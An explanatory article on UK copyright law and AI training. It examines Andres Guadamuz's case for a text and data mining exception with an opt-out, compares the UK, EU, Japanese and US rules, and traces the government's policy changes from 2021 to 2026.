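# Andres Guadamuz on UK copyright policy and AI training

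## Andres Guadamuz and the UK law on copying works to train AI

Andres Guadamuz is Reader in Intellectual Property Law at the University of Sussex and editor in chief of the *Journal of World Intellectual Property*. According to his university staff profile, *Dr Andres Guadamuz*, he works mainly on AI and copyright, open licensing, cryptocurrencies and smart contracts, and has written two books and over 40 articles and book chapters. In *Cybercrime under control* (2007), he dated the first post on his blog, TechnoLlama, to 20 October 2004. In a March 2026 post on the blog, *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he traced his writing on AI and text and data mining (TDM) back to 2012, and on generative AI to 2015. TDM is the automated analysis of text, images or other data for patterns, and it usually requires copying the material first.

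Since 2022 Guadamuz has argued that the UK should adopt an exception that lets people copy protected works for text and data mining (TDM) without the rightsholder's permission, and that this exception should cover commercial AI training at least as far as EU law does. In a July 2025 article on TechnoLlama, he added that authors should have at least a robust way to opt out by declaring that their works may not be mined.

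The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining (TDM) currently covers only non-commercial research. A company that wants to train a commercial model in the UK on other people's works therefore needs their permission, unless another exception applies.

### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright gives authors control over certain acts, including copying a work but not looking at it. An art student can therefore study a thousand drawings in a gallery without a licence. To train an AI on the same drawings, a developer must first store them on a computer, which makes copies.

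The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several stages at which training an AI model can involve copying. First, someone gathers material into a dataset, often with a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. The developer downloads the dataset and pre-processes it by removing duplicates, converting files to a standard format and often compressing them, which may involve temporary copying on a large scale. Training itself may create further copies. Under section 17 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA), the main UK copyright statute, the medium and form of a copy make no difference. Compressing a work does not necessarily prevent the result from being a copy either. In the report's example, a heavily compressed image of a drawing of a cartoon mouse is still a copy as long as it keeps the shapes, and the combination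 of shapes, in which the artist's creativity lies.

Whether the finished model also contains copies is a separate and more contested question. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights slightly with each example, and Google told the government that what remains is a network of "learned relationships", not a database. Rightsholders dispute this, and some models have reproduced song lyrics or passages of novels. The need for permission does not depend on the answer, because the copies made while developing the model are enough to raise it. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the same view of EU law in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026). He concluded that using works to train large language models involves acts of reproduction.

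Guadamuz gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry on 11 October 2022, recorded in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *A creative future* (2022). Lord Hall asked him what it means for a work to be "in that dataset". Guadamuz described LAION, a public collection that he put at 4.5 billion images, each with a description, so that a model trained on it can connect the words "Van Gogh" with what a Van Gogh looks like. He had searched it and found three photographs of himself. The copyright in those would normally belong to whoever took them. He told the committee that putting together such a collection could infringe copyright, but an exception could protect a person who did it for research. Lord Hall suggested that the end usage was key, and Guadamuz agreed that it was "absolutely key".

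Guadamuz mistakenly described LAION as including copies of the images. According to the UK Government's report, the LAION datasets contain links and descriptions, not the images themselves. His legal point still holds, because a developer who trains on LAION has to download the images from those links, and the developer's purpose then matters.

### What section 29A allows

The UK research exception is section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* (CDPA). *The Copyright and Rights in Performances (Research, Education, Libraries and Archives) Regulations* (2014) added it to the Act.

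Both the person who makes the copy and the person who carries out the analysis must have lawful access to the work. The section does not define "lawful access", but a library subscription would provide it, and on an ordinary reading people would also have lawful access to a web page that its owner has left open to the public.

The copy must also be made for a computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose", a condition most AI companies don't meet. The word "sole" appears to exclude mixed projects, and according to the University of Sheffield's guide for researchers, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, the exception doesn't cover any directly or indirectly profit-making purpose. The wording doesn't restrict the exception to universities, so a company employee could rely on it for research with no commercial aim. It would not cover a professor who was building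 a product.

The copy also needs a sufficient acknowledgement, unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons. A researcher can easily acknowledge a handful of novels, but would presumably have to rely on that exemption when copying billions of images.

Finally, a contract cannot override the exception. If a journal's subscription terms forbid mining, the ban is unenforceable against a subscriber who meets the other conditions. Trapova and Gervassis (2022), in *UKIPO’s public consultation on AI and IP*, call the exception "imperative" for this reason. An author therefore has no right to refuse mining that falls within section 29A, but can still decline to give access to the work.

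The section also makes it an infringement to pass a copy to another person without the copyright owner's authorisation, or to use it for any purpose other than the permitted analysis. These restrictions are the strongest statutory support for Guadamuz's remark about end usage. A university cannot collect a million illustrations for research and then give them to a company for a commercial model without the owners' permission, even if the original collection was lawful. The law firm Bristows reasonably called the exception "very narrowly circumscribed" in *The text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023).

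### The EU, Japan and the United States

Other jurisdictions draw the line in different places.

| Rule | Who may copy | For what purpose | Can the author refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access | Non-commercial research | No, and a contract term cannot change this |
| EU, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions with lawful access | Scientific research | No |
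| EU, Article 4 | Anyone with lawful access | Any purpose, including commercial ones | Yes, by reserving the right |
| Japan, Article 30-4 | Anyone | Analysis and other uses not meant for enjoyment of the work | No general opt-out, but technical barriers can have a similar effect |
| US, fair use | Anyone, at the risk of a lawsuit | No fixed list; courts weigh four factors | No, but the author can sue |

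The two EU rules come from the Digital Single Market Directive of 2019. In the prepared statement for the Lords that he posted on TechnoLlama, Guadamuz described Article 3 as similar to section 29A. That is a fair summary, but section 29A depends on the purpose of the research, while Article 3 depends first on the kind of institution that carries it out. Article 4, which has no UK counterpart, allows copying of any lawfully accessible work for any kind of mining until the rightsholder opts out. For works on the open web, the opt-out has to be machine-readable so that a crawler can detect it.

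The directive defines mining as automated analysis of text and data "to generate information" such as patterns, trends and correlations. This does not obviously describe training a model whose output is new text or pictures, and a Hungarian court put the question to the Court of Justice in a dispute between Like Company, a web publisher, and Google. Szpunar thought the question hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and advised the Court not to answer it. He discussed it anyway, warning that some of his views on such points were provisional. He considered that applying the exception to training satisfies the "three-step test", a treaty rule that exceptions must stay within special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. The Court has not yet ruled.

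According to the UK Government's report, Japan's exception allows a person to use a work if the aim is not to enjoy the "thoughts or sentiments" expressed in it, or to let someone else enjoy them. The standard example is feeding a drawing to a program for statistical analysis. The use must also not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's interests, which is the only limit Guadamuz mentioned when he summarised the law in July 2025. The report adds that, under guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, the exception does not cover generating material similar to protected works, datasets sold expressly for information analysis, or material behind technical restrictions. These restrictions include the Robots Exclusion Protocol, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit.

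Guadamuz told the Lords that, as far as he knew, the UK was the first country to pass an exception for text and data mining, and his prepared statement names Japan among the countries that followed. But Japan had already added an exception for computer-based information analysis, Article 47-7 of its Copyright Act, in 2009. It took effect in January 2010, more than four years before section 29A, and did not require a non-commercial purpose. The present rule, Article 30-4, replaced it in 2019. The UK did act five years before the EU adopted its directive.

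The United States has no specific TDM exception. A developer copies first and, if an author sues, pleads fair use. The court then considers the purpose and character of the use (including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", roughly whether it does something new with the work), the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on its market. In his July 2025 article, Guadamuz read two early decisions as a sign that training can be transformative in some circumstances, but he expected later rulings to go both ways. The Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) reports that in a June 2025 ruling Judge Chhabria accepted that training may be transformative in the abstract, but thought that market harm could outweigh this. He rejected the comparison with teaching children to write, because one person with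 a model could produce countless competing works with very little time or creativity. By March 2026, according to the UK Government's report, claimants had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases over AI in the US courts, most of them involving fair use.

### One portfolio under four laws

Suppose a company copies every picture from an illustrator's public web portfolio without a licence, stores the files and uses them, with millions of others, to train an image model that it will sell by subscription. Suppose too that all the copying takes place in the country whose law is in question, since a country's copyright law governs only acts done there.

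In the UK the company probably has lawful access, because the portfolio is public, but section 29A does not cover the copying because its purpose is commercial. Some developers cite section 28A, an exception for temporary copies. It is a poor fit for files that the company keeps as a training set, because the copies must be transient or incidental to a technological process. Without a licence the company infringes, and the illustrator can refuse permission without having done anything in advance to reserve that right.

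In the EU, the company cannot use Article 3 because it is not a research organisation, but it can invoke Article 4. If the courts accept training as a form of mining, the copying is lawful unless the illustrator has put a machine-readable reservation on the website, in which case the company needs permission. A sentence on the "About" page objecting to AI training might not be enough. According to the UK Government's report, several aspects of the EU exceptions remain unclear.

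Japanese law would probably allow the copying, because the company wants to extract statistical patterns from the pictures, not display them. The answer could change if the company intended its model to imitate this illustrator's drawings closely enough to produce similar works, or if the portfolio carried instructions that keep crawlers out. The illustrator has no general right to opt out, but under the agency's guidance a technical block can have nearly the same effect.

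In the United States, neither side can be sure of the outcome beforehand. The company would argue that the training is transformative. The illustrator could point to the commercial purpose, the creative nature of the pictures and the copying of whole works, but the strongest evidence would be that the model's output is taking commissions away. An objection published on the site might settle the matter in the EU, but it does not in the United States, and the illustrator may have to pay for a lawsuit to find out whether the training was lawful.

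### Timeline of UK policy, 2021 to December 2026

- 29 October 2021: The UK Intellectual Property Office opens a consultation on AI, copyright and patents, with several options for TDM.
- 7 January 2022: The consultation closes, as Trapova and Gervassis record.
- 28 June 2022: The government announces plans for a TDM exception for any purpose, without an opt-out; the date is in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022).
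- 11 October 2022: Guadamuz gives evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee.
- February 2023: George Freeman, the science minister, tells MPs that the government will not proceed with the June 2022 plan.
- 17 December 2024: The government opens a new consultation on copyright and AI and prefers an exception with an opt-out.
- 25 February 2025: The consultation closes, with 11,520 responses.
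- 19 June 2025: The Data (Use and Access) Act becomes law and obliges the government to report on copyright and AI.
- November 2025: The High Court rejects the copyright claim of Getty Images against the AI company Stability AI; Getty takes it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.
- 18 March 2026: The government publishes its report and no longer prefers an exception with an opt-out.
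- 27 August 2026: Replying to a petition, Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, the government says that its review of creators' control over their works will cover transparency about training data.
- December 2026: Section 29A remains the UK's only TDM exception.

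## The 2022 proposal for an exception without an opt-out

In October 2021 the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government agency responsible for copyright, opened a consultation that gave respondents five options on text and data mining. According to Trapova and Gervassis, option 0 left the law unchanged, option 1 improved licensing, and option 2 extended the research exception to commercial research and to databases. Options 3 and 4 both allowed mining for any purpose, but only option 3 let rightsholders opt out. The consultation of December 2024 numbered its options differently.

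Guadamuz was among those who replied. In his prepared statement for the Lords, posted on TechnoLlama, he recalled suggesting that the UK "should at least match the EU exception", so option 3 was his minimum. On 28 June 2022 the government announced that it had chosen option 4.

### What the government decided

Anyone with lawful access to a work could have mined it for any purpose, including training a commercial model, without asking the owner. The exception would have applied to copyright and to database right, a separate right that protects investment in compiling a database. Rightsholders could not have opted out or used a contract to forbid mining. They would also "no longer be able to charge for UK licences for TDM", according to the government's full response, quoted in Zacco's *UK Government publishes its response to a public consultation*.

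Owners would have kept control over access. According to the UK government's press release *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, they could still charge people to see their works, but could not charge extra for mining them. A newspaper could therefore have put its articles behind a subscription and raised the price, but could not have sold subscribers a second licence to mine the same articles. An illustrator with a free public portfolio would have had fewer options, and might have had to take the pictures down or put them behind a login to control access.

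The government wanted to use its freedom to set copyright law after leaving the EU, and to make the UK a "location of choice" for data mining and AI development. It was also responding to complaints about licensing. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog in August 2022, some users said in the consultation that licence fees had priced them out of research projects, and others said that licensing was unworkable for projects using works from many individual owners. The government expected small businesses, journalists and public health researchers to benefit as well as AI developers. Respondents had supplied no quantitative evidence on licensing, so ministers decided to end the licensing market without figures from the consultation on its value.

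The same blog post called the plan "commendable" and probably better for research and investment than the EU's rules. Guadamuz thus gave more cautious advice than some other copyright scholars.

### What Guadamuz told the Lords

Guadamuz appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 11 October 2022, over three months after the government's decision. Baroness Bull asked him what a commercial opt-out would mean for creators. He called it "a good compromise", because artists could refuse to have their work included in a training dataset. He did not know how it would turn out in practice, and did not think anybody did. The pandemic had intervened, and member states were only starting to implement the EU directive.

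Later, Baroness Harding asked the witnesses what the UK should do to embrace AI. Guadamuz answered that the exception should change "at least to meet the standard of the European Union", because otherwise some companies "may just go to France, Amsterdam or wherever".

The government had already gone further than that minimum. Guadamuz explained the difference to the peers and praised the IPO for doing "a fantastic job" with its consultations, but he neither endorsed the missing opt-out nor asked ministers to restore it. Pinsent Masons' *UK text and data mining copyright exception proposals* reads too much into his comparison with EU law by presenting it as part of the opposition that the committee heard. His praise for the opt-out suggests that he preferred to have one, but his words "at least" also allow for a wider exception.

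Moments before making his argument about companies leaving, Guadamuz told the committee that the UK was already a leader in AI "without any changes in the law", and gave the example of Stability AI, a British start-up valued at $1 billion. If a company could reach that size under section 29A, the narrow exception was not obviously holding the industry back. The two statements can both be true, because the EU's exception was new and might have started to draw companies away later. But this was a prediction, and Guadamuz named no company that had moved or was planning to. The effects of the EU's rules on where companies settle were as uncertain in 2022 as the effects of the opt-out. A valuation is also little evidence of where a company copies its training data, which is what matters under copyright law.

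### The publishers' case for licensing

Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, objected to the exception, which he called "a sledgehammer to crack a nut", but not to AI itself. Publishers already used AI to detect plagiarism, forecast demand and adapt teaching materials to individual pupils, and he did not expect it to displace many authors.

Conway wanted option 1, which would have kept commercial mining under licence. He valued text and data mining licences at £335 million a year to publishers, or 5 per cent of the £6.7 billion he gave for the whole industry, and thought this young market would grow unless the law undercut it. He also objected that the exception treated a large American technology company the same as a tiny start-up in the north of England, since both could use his members' data for free.

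Publishers pay people to make datasets accurate and balanced. Conway also argued that if publishers could no longer earn a return on that work, they would have less reason to invest in it, and AI systems trained on the data would give worse results.

The £335 million is an industry estimate, and Conway gave the committee no breakdown of it. The exception would not have eliminated the whole sum, because publishers could have recovered some of it by charging more for access. "For free" was an overstatement for data behind a subscription but accurate for material on the open web. In a letter quoted by the law firm Wiggin, the Publishers Content Forum, an industry group, said that some businesses would therefore have to leave the UK market or put up paywalls around content that anyone could read without charge.

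Most of this is a stronger argument against the government's version of the exception than against the one Guadamuz had suggested. An EU-style opt-out lets a publisher reserve its rights across its whole catalogue and keep selling licences to mine it.

Conway's last objection was that such a broad exception might breach the UK's treaty obligations. In the transcript he cites the "Berlin convention", evidently the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty and the original source of the three-step test. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, rightsholders were expected to raise this point, but there were strong arguments against it, including some scholars' view that text and data mining falls outside international copyright rules altogether. Much would have depended on the wording of the exception, and the government never published a draft.

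### The individual performer

Paul Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, said that opting out is harder for an individual performer than for a corporation or a big photojournalism firm. He called it "highly complex" for performers, who have to find and remove their own work. Guadamuz's compromise would therefore have served Conway's members better than Fleming's.

Equity had 47,000 members, and Fleming estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of them earned less than £20,000 a year from the industry. Many supported their theatre work with better-paid jobs elsewhere, and AI was taking those jobs first. Synthetic voices now sang radio jingles, and computers generated the crowds and battle scenes that had employed supporting artists. He asked why a games company would hire several performers for their movements if it could "wantonly data mine".

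Fleming wanted the UK to ratify the Beijing treaty on audiovisual performances, which it had signed, so that his union, Equity, could bargain from a stronger legal position. He did not ask for statutory royalties. Equity's agreements had worked for "Star Wars", where producers re-animated well-known actors on negotiated terms, but the union had only one agreement in video games, a newer field.

### Competition from cheap output

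Guadamuz shared much of this concern about livelihoods. In his TechnoLlama statement, he named competition as the main challenge for human creators and wrote that artists were "rightly complaining". He did not think it mattered whether machines could equal human art. A passable picture still competes with an illustrator's work if it is free and takes only a few words to make. As an example, he told the committee that people used to laugh at machine translation, but that the translation profession was now "almost dying out".

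He told the peers that he did not know what the answer was. Apart from universal basic income, he saw no way to avoid some of AI's effects in the workplace "short of an outright ban", which he was not recommending. He called for a wide public discussion.

This pessimism helps explain how he could worry about artists and still favour a wider exception. A model trained only on licensed pictures would also produce cheap pictures, so requiring permission would not remove the competition. It could still reduce the harm to artists, because licence fees would pay some creators and might raise the price of the output. Guadamuz did not discuss this trade-off in his evidence. He came closest when he suggested that the government might support tools that let creators control how others use their works.

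### Who owns what a machine makes

The 2021 consultation also asked about section 9(3) of the CDPA, which concerns computer output rather than AI training. When a computer generates a work without a human author, the section treats whoever made the arrangements needed to create it as the author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years.

Guadamuz, like many other academics, asked the government to keep the section unchanged. Parliament had passed it with older automated systems in mind, but he saw nothing to prevent courts from applying it to AI. He compared the program to a pen when considering whether its maker or its user should get the copyright. A pen's manufacturer has no claim on what people write with it, and Adobe does not own the pictures people make in Photoshop. He admitted that the analogy was imperfect, since an image model supplies most of what is in the picture, while a pen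 adds nothing to the words.

Baroness Bull put the main legal objection to him. Copyright protects only original works, and the test of originality depends on human qualities that a machine lacks. Guadamuz agreed that the two rules might clash and said no court had yet settled the matter.

The government took his advice here. In the consultation outcome, published under the same title as the press release, it found no evidence that protecting computer-generated works did any harm, and thought AI was at too early a stage for a proper evaluation. In the December 2024 consultation, however, the government preferred to remove the special rules and apply the ordinary tests for copyright to such works, according to Simkins' *Copyright and AI*.

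### How the proposal fell

The exception was government policy for seven months, and ministers were divided over it for part of that time. Julia Lopez, a minister in the culture department, told the Lords committee that she was "not convinced of the value of this piece of work" and "fairly confident" that it would not proceed.

On 17 January 2023 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *At risk: our creative future*. The committee called the plan "misguided" and thought it took too little account of the potential harm to the creative industries, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries*. It told the IPO to pause the changes "immediately" and assess their impact, according to Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining*. Even then, an IPO spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that the agency was still discussing "implementation options".

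Two weeks later, on 1 February, the science minister George Freeman told MPs that the proposals "were not correct" and that he and Lopez did not want to proceed with them. His main reasons were that the plan had provoked a "huge response" that officials should have picked up before announcing it, and that the government lacked data on which parts of the licensing market were working. He also blamed political turmoil and said that the proposals had come out after he left the government. That cannot be right, because in the press release of 28 June 2022 he promised, as science minister, that the new rules would be "a catalyst for our innovators".

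Freeman partly defended the IPO's reasoning. He said that the EU, the United States, Japan and Singapore all had wider rules than the UK, and that researchers struggled to find the owners of material on the internet. Damian Collins, a former chair of the Commons culture committee, replied that none of those rules was as wide as the British plan. He said Singapore's came closest, but Singapore was not a net exporter of music. Freeman accepted that the law had to suit the economy it regulated. He said creators needed to be able to "just opt out", and also to license their work if they wished. His position was much closer to Guadamuz's compromise than to the policy he was abandoning, although he did not propose a new exception.

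The music industry was relieved. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, the chief executive of UK Music, said in its *Cross-party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* (2023) that the exception would have opened the way to "music laundering".

In place of the exception, the government promised a code of practice. According to Kirk and Shandler's *UK Government to Consult AI Firms and Creative Sector* (2023), AI companies and rightsholders were to agree by the summer of 2023 on developers' access to protected works and on protections for rightsholders when models generate output. If they did not agree on the code or adopt it, legislation might follow. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, welcomed the change on 7 July. In Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries (Communications and Digital Committee Report) Debate* (2023), she said the old plan "threw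 creative sector businesses under the bus" needlessly, because many businesses already combined technology with creative work at a profit.

No code appeared that summer, and by February 2024 the working group had failed to agree on one. *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice on genAI* (2024), on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, describes the attempt. The government had threatened to legislate but did not, and section 29A stayed as it was. Ministers opened another consultation in December 2024.

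## The December 2024 consultation and the case for an exception with an opt-out

A new Labour government opened the next consultation on 17 December 2024, and its ministers wrote in the foreword that the "status quo cannot continue". They wanted rightsholders to control the use of their work and be able to charge for it, AI developers to have wide and lawful access to good data, and both sides to know more about which works were used to train a model. The consultation paper set out four options.

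| Option | What would change | The government's view in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No change | Nothing | Would prolong legal uncertainty for both sides |
| 1. Licences in all cases | Developers would need an express licence, and could not avoid this by training abroad and then selling in the UK | More control for rightsholders, but less investment, and some of the best models might not reach the UK |
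| 2. Broad exception | Anyone with lawful access could mine works for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Good for developers, but rightsholders could neither control the use of their works nor charge for it |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | As option 2, unless the rightsholder had opted out; developers would have to be more open about their training data | Preferred |

Option 2 resembled the plan that ministers had dropped in 2023. Option 3 was close to Article 4 of the EU directive, the minimum that Guadamuz had recommended since the previous consultation.

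The government expected news publishers, for example, to opt out routinely with a machine-readable signal and sell licences to developers who wanted their articles. Material that nobody had reserved, which the government expected to be less valuable, would be free to use.

The opt-out depended on copyright owners having a good way to signal their refusal, and the government admitted that none existed. Over half of news publishers already blocked the main generative AI crawlers with robots.txt, the Robots Exclusion Protocol file. But robots.txt applies to a whole site rather than to individual pictures, and owners cannot use it to allow search engines while refusing generative AI. Ministers therefore promised not to introduce the exception without effective standards for opting out and rules on transparency.

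### Guadamuz's argument

In July 2025, five months after the consultation closed, Guadamuz published "AI and Copyright in the UK" on SSRN, a repository for academic papers, and on TechnoLlama. He argued that AI models need vast amounts of data, so the law on using data affects where companies develop them, and the UK is at a disadvantage because other countries have more permissive laws. An exception with "at least a robust opt-out mechanism", he said, would attract investment and help British AI companies grow. He thought creators had little to fear from it, because he saw no evidence that similar exceptions had harmed them in the EU or Japan. He concluded that the UK should adopt an exception along the lines of option 3.

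### Data, licences and other countries' laws

The need for data is the least controversial part of the case for an exception. According to the UK Government's March 2026 report, a general-purpose model requires billions of data points, which inevitably include copyright works.

Developers could in principle buy licences instead of relying on an exception. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment that accompanied the report, puts worldwide revenue from AI training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1 per cent of global investment in AI in 2024. Developers could apparently afford to pay more. But this revenue is probably low partly because they take so much from the open web for free. Nobody can negotiate separately with the owners of several billion web pages.

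Licensing is more practical for the smaller, specialised datasets that companies use to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further for a particular task). AI training in the UK is often fine-tuning, and the government knew of no frontier models being trained in UK data centres. Guadamuz's point about data is therefore strongest for frontier training, which the UK would first have to attract. An exception might still help small firms that fine-tune models in the UK, since they can't move their training abroad as easily as Google or OpenAI can.

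Guadamuz also wrote of a "growing international consensus" on the need for more flexible copyright law. The EU, Japan and Singapore all have exceptions that cover commercial mining. He described American law as "functionally similar" to option 3, but fair use gives authors no opt-out. Since he wrote, Australia has announced that it will not introduce a TDM exception, and an Indian government department has proposed a compulsory paid licence that would let developers train on any work they can lawfully access. "Consensus" is therefore too strong a word, but developers can still go to more permissive countries, which is all his argument requires.

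### The £3.2 billion estimate

Guadamuz relied on a study by the consultancy Europe Economics to estimate the economic benefit of an exception. The study was commissioned by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. He reported that the UK could attract £3.2 billion a year in AI investment with a commercial exception, and could lose £0.8 billion to £1.8 billion a year without one. According to CCIA's *New Research Shows the Importance of Copyright and AI Regulation* (2025), the £3.2 billion covers only the AI investment that depends on text and data mining. Total AI investment would be about £4.8 billion at the study's exchange rate.

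Europe Economics' *Estimating the impact on investment of a commercial TDM exception* (2025) gives the calculation in dollars:

1. Global investment in AI would reach $320 billion in 2025. The UK's historical share is 2 per cent, or $6.4 billion.
2. In a poll of 500 developers, investors and others in the UK AI industry, the average estimate was that 67.5 per cent of the work behind AI investment relied on public data that might be in copyright. This makes $4.3 billion of the UK's investment sensitive to the law on mining.
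3. The same calculation for 2024 gives $3.2 billion.
4. With an exception, the UK would keep its share and receive the full $4.3 billion. Without one, investment would either stay at $3.2 billion or fall by 40 per cent to $1.9 billion.

The 40 per cent figure also comes from the poll. Respondents thought, on average, that about 60 per cent of the work would stay in the UK if training on public data carried a legal risk.

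The lower estimate of the loss, £0.8 billion, is therefore just one year of worldwide growth in AI investment. Europe Economics assumed that the UK would share in that growth if it had an exception and would otherwise miss all of it. The higher estimate adds the opinions of people in the industry, many of whom would presumably benefit from an exception. Neither estimate is based on what investors did when a country changed its law on text and data mining.

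Another problem is that the UK gained its 2 per cent share under section 29A, with no commercial exception. Europe Economics replied that some investors may have come because they expected a wider exception, and might leave if the government formally refused one. Its main evidence was again the poll, in which 76 per cent of respondents thought the industry would probably reconsider whether the UK was competitive.

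Europe Economics checked its estimate of $1.1 billion to $2.4 billion a year against two older studies of copyright rulings and investment in cloud computing. After it adjusted their results for the size of the UK economy and for later growth, a favourable American ruling implied a similar effect of $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion a year. Restrictive rulings in France and Germany implied only $575 million. It acknowledged that these comparisons were rough.

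The study is also weak support for option 3 in particular. Europe Economics took no view on opt-outs and assumed that the UK could design an "effective" exception. If owners reserved most of the material that developers wanted, option 3 might not be effective in that sense. In the same poll, 83 per cent of respondents said a transparency requirement, which option 3 included, would probably delay AI services in the UK. The figures fit option 2 better than option 3, which Guadamuz was defending.

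The government's impact assessment puts no monetary value on any of the options. Officials thought option 3 would make the UK more attractive to AI developers than it is now, but less attractive than option 2 would. The size of the effect would depend on how many copyright owners opted out.

Their evidence on whether copyright is holding the industry back is mixed. UK companies developed about 11 per cent of the world's "notable" AI models in 2010–14, about 3 per cent in 2020–24 and none in 2025. Copyright may have contributed to the decline, but so may energy costs and access to computing power. The wider AI sector did well over the same period, and its contribution to the economy more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, to £12 billion. About a third of UK AI start-ups in one survey were considering relocating, mainly for better funding and a larger market. Some also mentioned regulation,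 which covers much more than copyright.

Guadamuz is probably right that an exception would attract some investment, but the government can't tell from the available evidence whether it would be billions of pounds or very little.

### Creators in the EU and Japan

Guadamuz wrote that there was "no evidence" that the EU's opt-out system had harmed its creative industries. He put their value added at €600 billion a year and their turnover at roughly €500 billion. These figures must cover different groups of organisations, since value added is normally only part of turnover. He also noted that turnover was about €60 billion higher in 2022 than in 2020, and that the sector appeared to have kept growing in 2023 and 2024.

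The comparison between 2020 and 2022 is weak evidence about AI. The pandemic had depressed turnover in 2020, as Guadamuz recognised, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. He had told the Lords in October 2022 that member states were only starting to implement the directive. Only the estimates for 2023 and 2024 cover a time when many people were using generative AI.

Those estimates can't show what would have happened without the exception. The industry might have grown faster if developers had needed licences, or it might have grown at the same rate, because developers train so many models in the United States. Guadamuz said that growth in the EU appeared to be similar to growth in other developed economies. Comparing the EU with countries that have no such exception would be a better test, but he gave no figures for that comparison.

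Totals for a whole sector can also hide losses among individual artists. In the UK, 42 per cent of the creative industries' value added comes from IT, software and computer services, a category that includes AI developers. An AI boom could therefore raise the total while illustrators lose commissions.

Guadamuz made a similar argument about Japan, and thought its experience "helps to debunk" the claim that TDM exceptions harm creators. Japan's experience counts against predictions of rapid collapse, but doesn't rule out a smaller or slower loss, and he cited no figures on Japanese creators' incomes.

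### Objections to the opt-out

The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents creators' organisations, called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and impossible for large numbers of works. Martin Kretschmer and colleagues at CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, also considered opt-outs costly and hard to implement. As the UK Government summarised it, CREATe proposed concentrating on freeing research and development before a product reaches the market, and requiring licences and transparency when it does. Authors would not have to do anything in advance, but a developer could spend heavily on a model before finding out what the licences would cost.

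Opting out is getting easier, which is the best reply to the complaint about its burden. Cloudflare, a company that hosts websites and runs part of the internet's infrastructure, has started blocking AI crawlers by default unless their operators pay. This helps an illustrator who has her own website more than one who publishes on social media, where the platform may strip out any reservation of rights attached to the image file.

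Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive who campaigns for creators' rights, argues that opt-outs fail because other people hold copies of the same work. An illustrator might block crawlers from her portfolio, for example, but a crawler could still copy one of her drawings from the website of a café that commissioned it. The consultation paper raised this problem and suggested that reserving one copy might protect the others too. That would protect the illustrator better but give developers more work, because they would have to recognise the drawing wherever it appeared, perhaps by checking a central register. OpenAI objected to opt-outs that could take effect at any time, because it would have to review its data again before each training run.

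Newton-Rex also argues that few authors use opt-outs. Several AI companies feared instead that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be useless. Both could be right, because they are thinking of different owners. By one estimate in the UK government's impact assessment, 79 per cent of top news sites already have some protection against AI scraping, while many freelancers may not know how to opt out. Option 3 could therefore deny developers the journalism they most want and still leave freelancers' work unprotected.

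UK Music objected on principle, saying consent "must be obtained, never assumed". That can't be an absolute rule, because copyright law already has exceptions that need no consent, including quotation and section 29A. But those exceptions don't let a company copy whole catalogues to build a commercial product that may compete with the copied works.

Other critics wanted a wider exception. The British and Irish Law, Education and Technology Association (BILETA), an academic body, preferred option 2, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, argued that the other options would entrench the advantage of the "tech giants" over start-ups. A large company can train abroad or use posts from its own social network, which a start-up usually can't. The strongest objection to option 2 is that it poses the greatest risk to licensing income.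 It might also give developers less than they hoped if copyright owners responded with paywalls, which publishers had warned of under the 2022 plan.

In the TechnoLlama article, Guadamuz conceded that the EU's opt-out had "presented some practical challenges" and that there were "justified issues" with it, particularly over how owners reserve their rights. He wanted the British version to be "robust" and "workable", but did not explain how to make it so. This is a serious gap in his case, because the government had made a workable opt-out a condition of introducing the exception.

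### The response and the government's retreat

Of the 11,520 responses to the consultation, 81 per cent favoured option 1 and 10 per cent option 0. Only 3 per cent chose option 3, and even fewer chose option 2. Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI* reports that an earlier count of the online responses alone had put option 1 at 88 per cent, and that over 3,000 responses were based on template letters. Most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries, so the percentages are evidence of how strongly those groups felt rather than of public opinion.

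In *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, published on 6 March 2026, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told the government to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and build a licensing market instead. The committee found only limited evidence that weaker copyright would significantly expand the AI sector, and thought it a "poor bet" to sacrifice creative capacity for "speculative AI gains".

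The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee rejected the policy that Guadamuz favoured, but used his written evidence to explain how AI development involves copyright. The committee drew on his evidence and that of Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University, to describe four stages: data collection and pre-processing, training, inference and output. At the inference stage, the finished model handles a user's query, sometimes with material fetched from a website or database.

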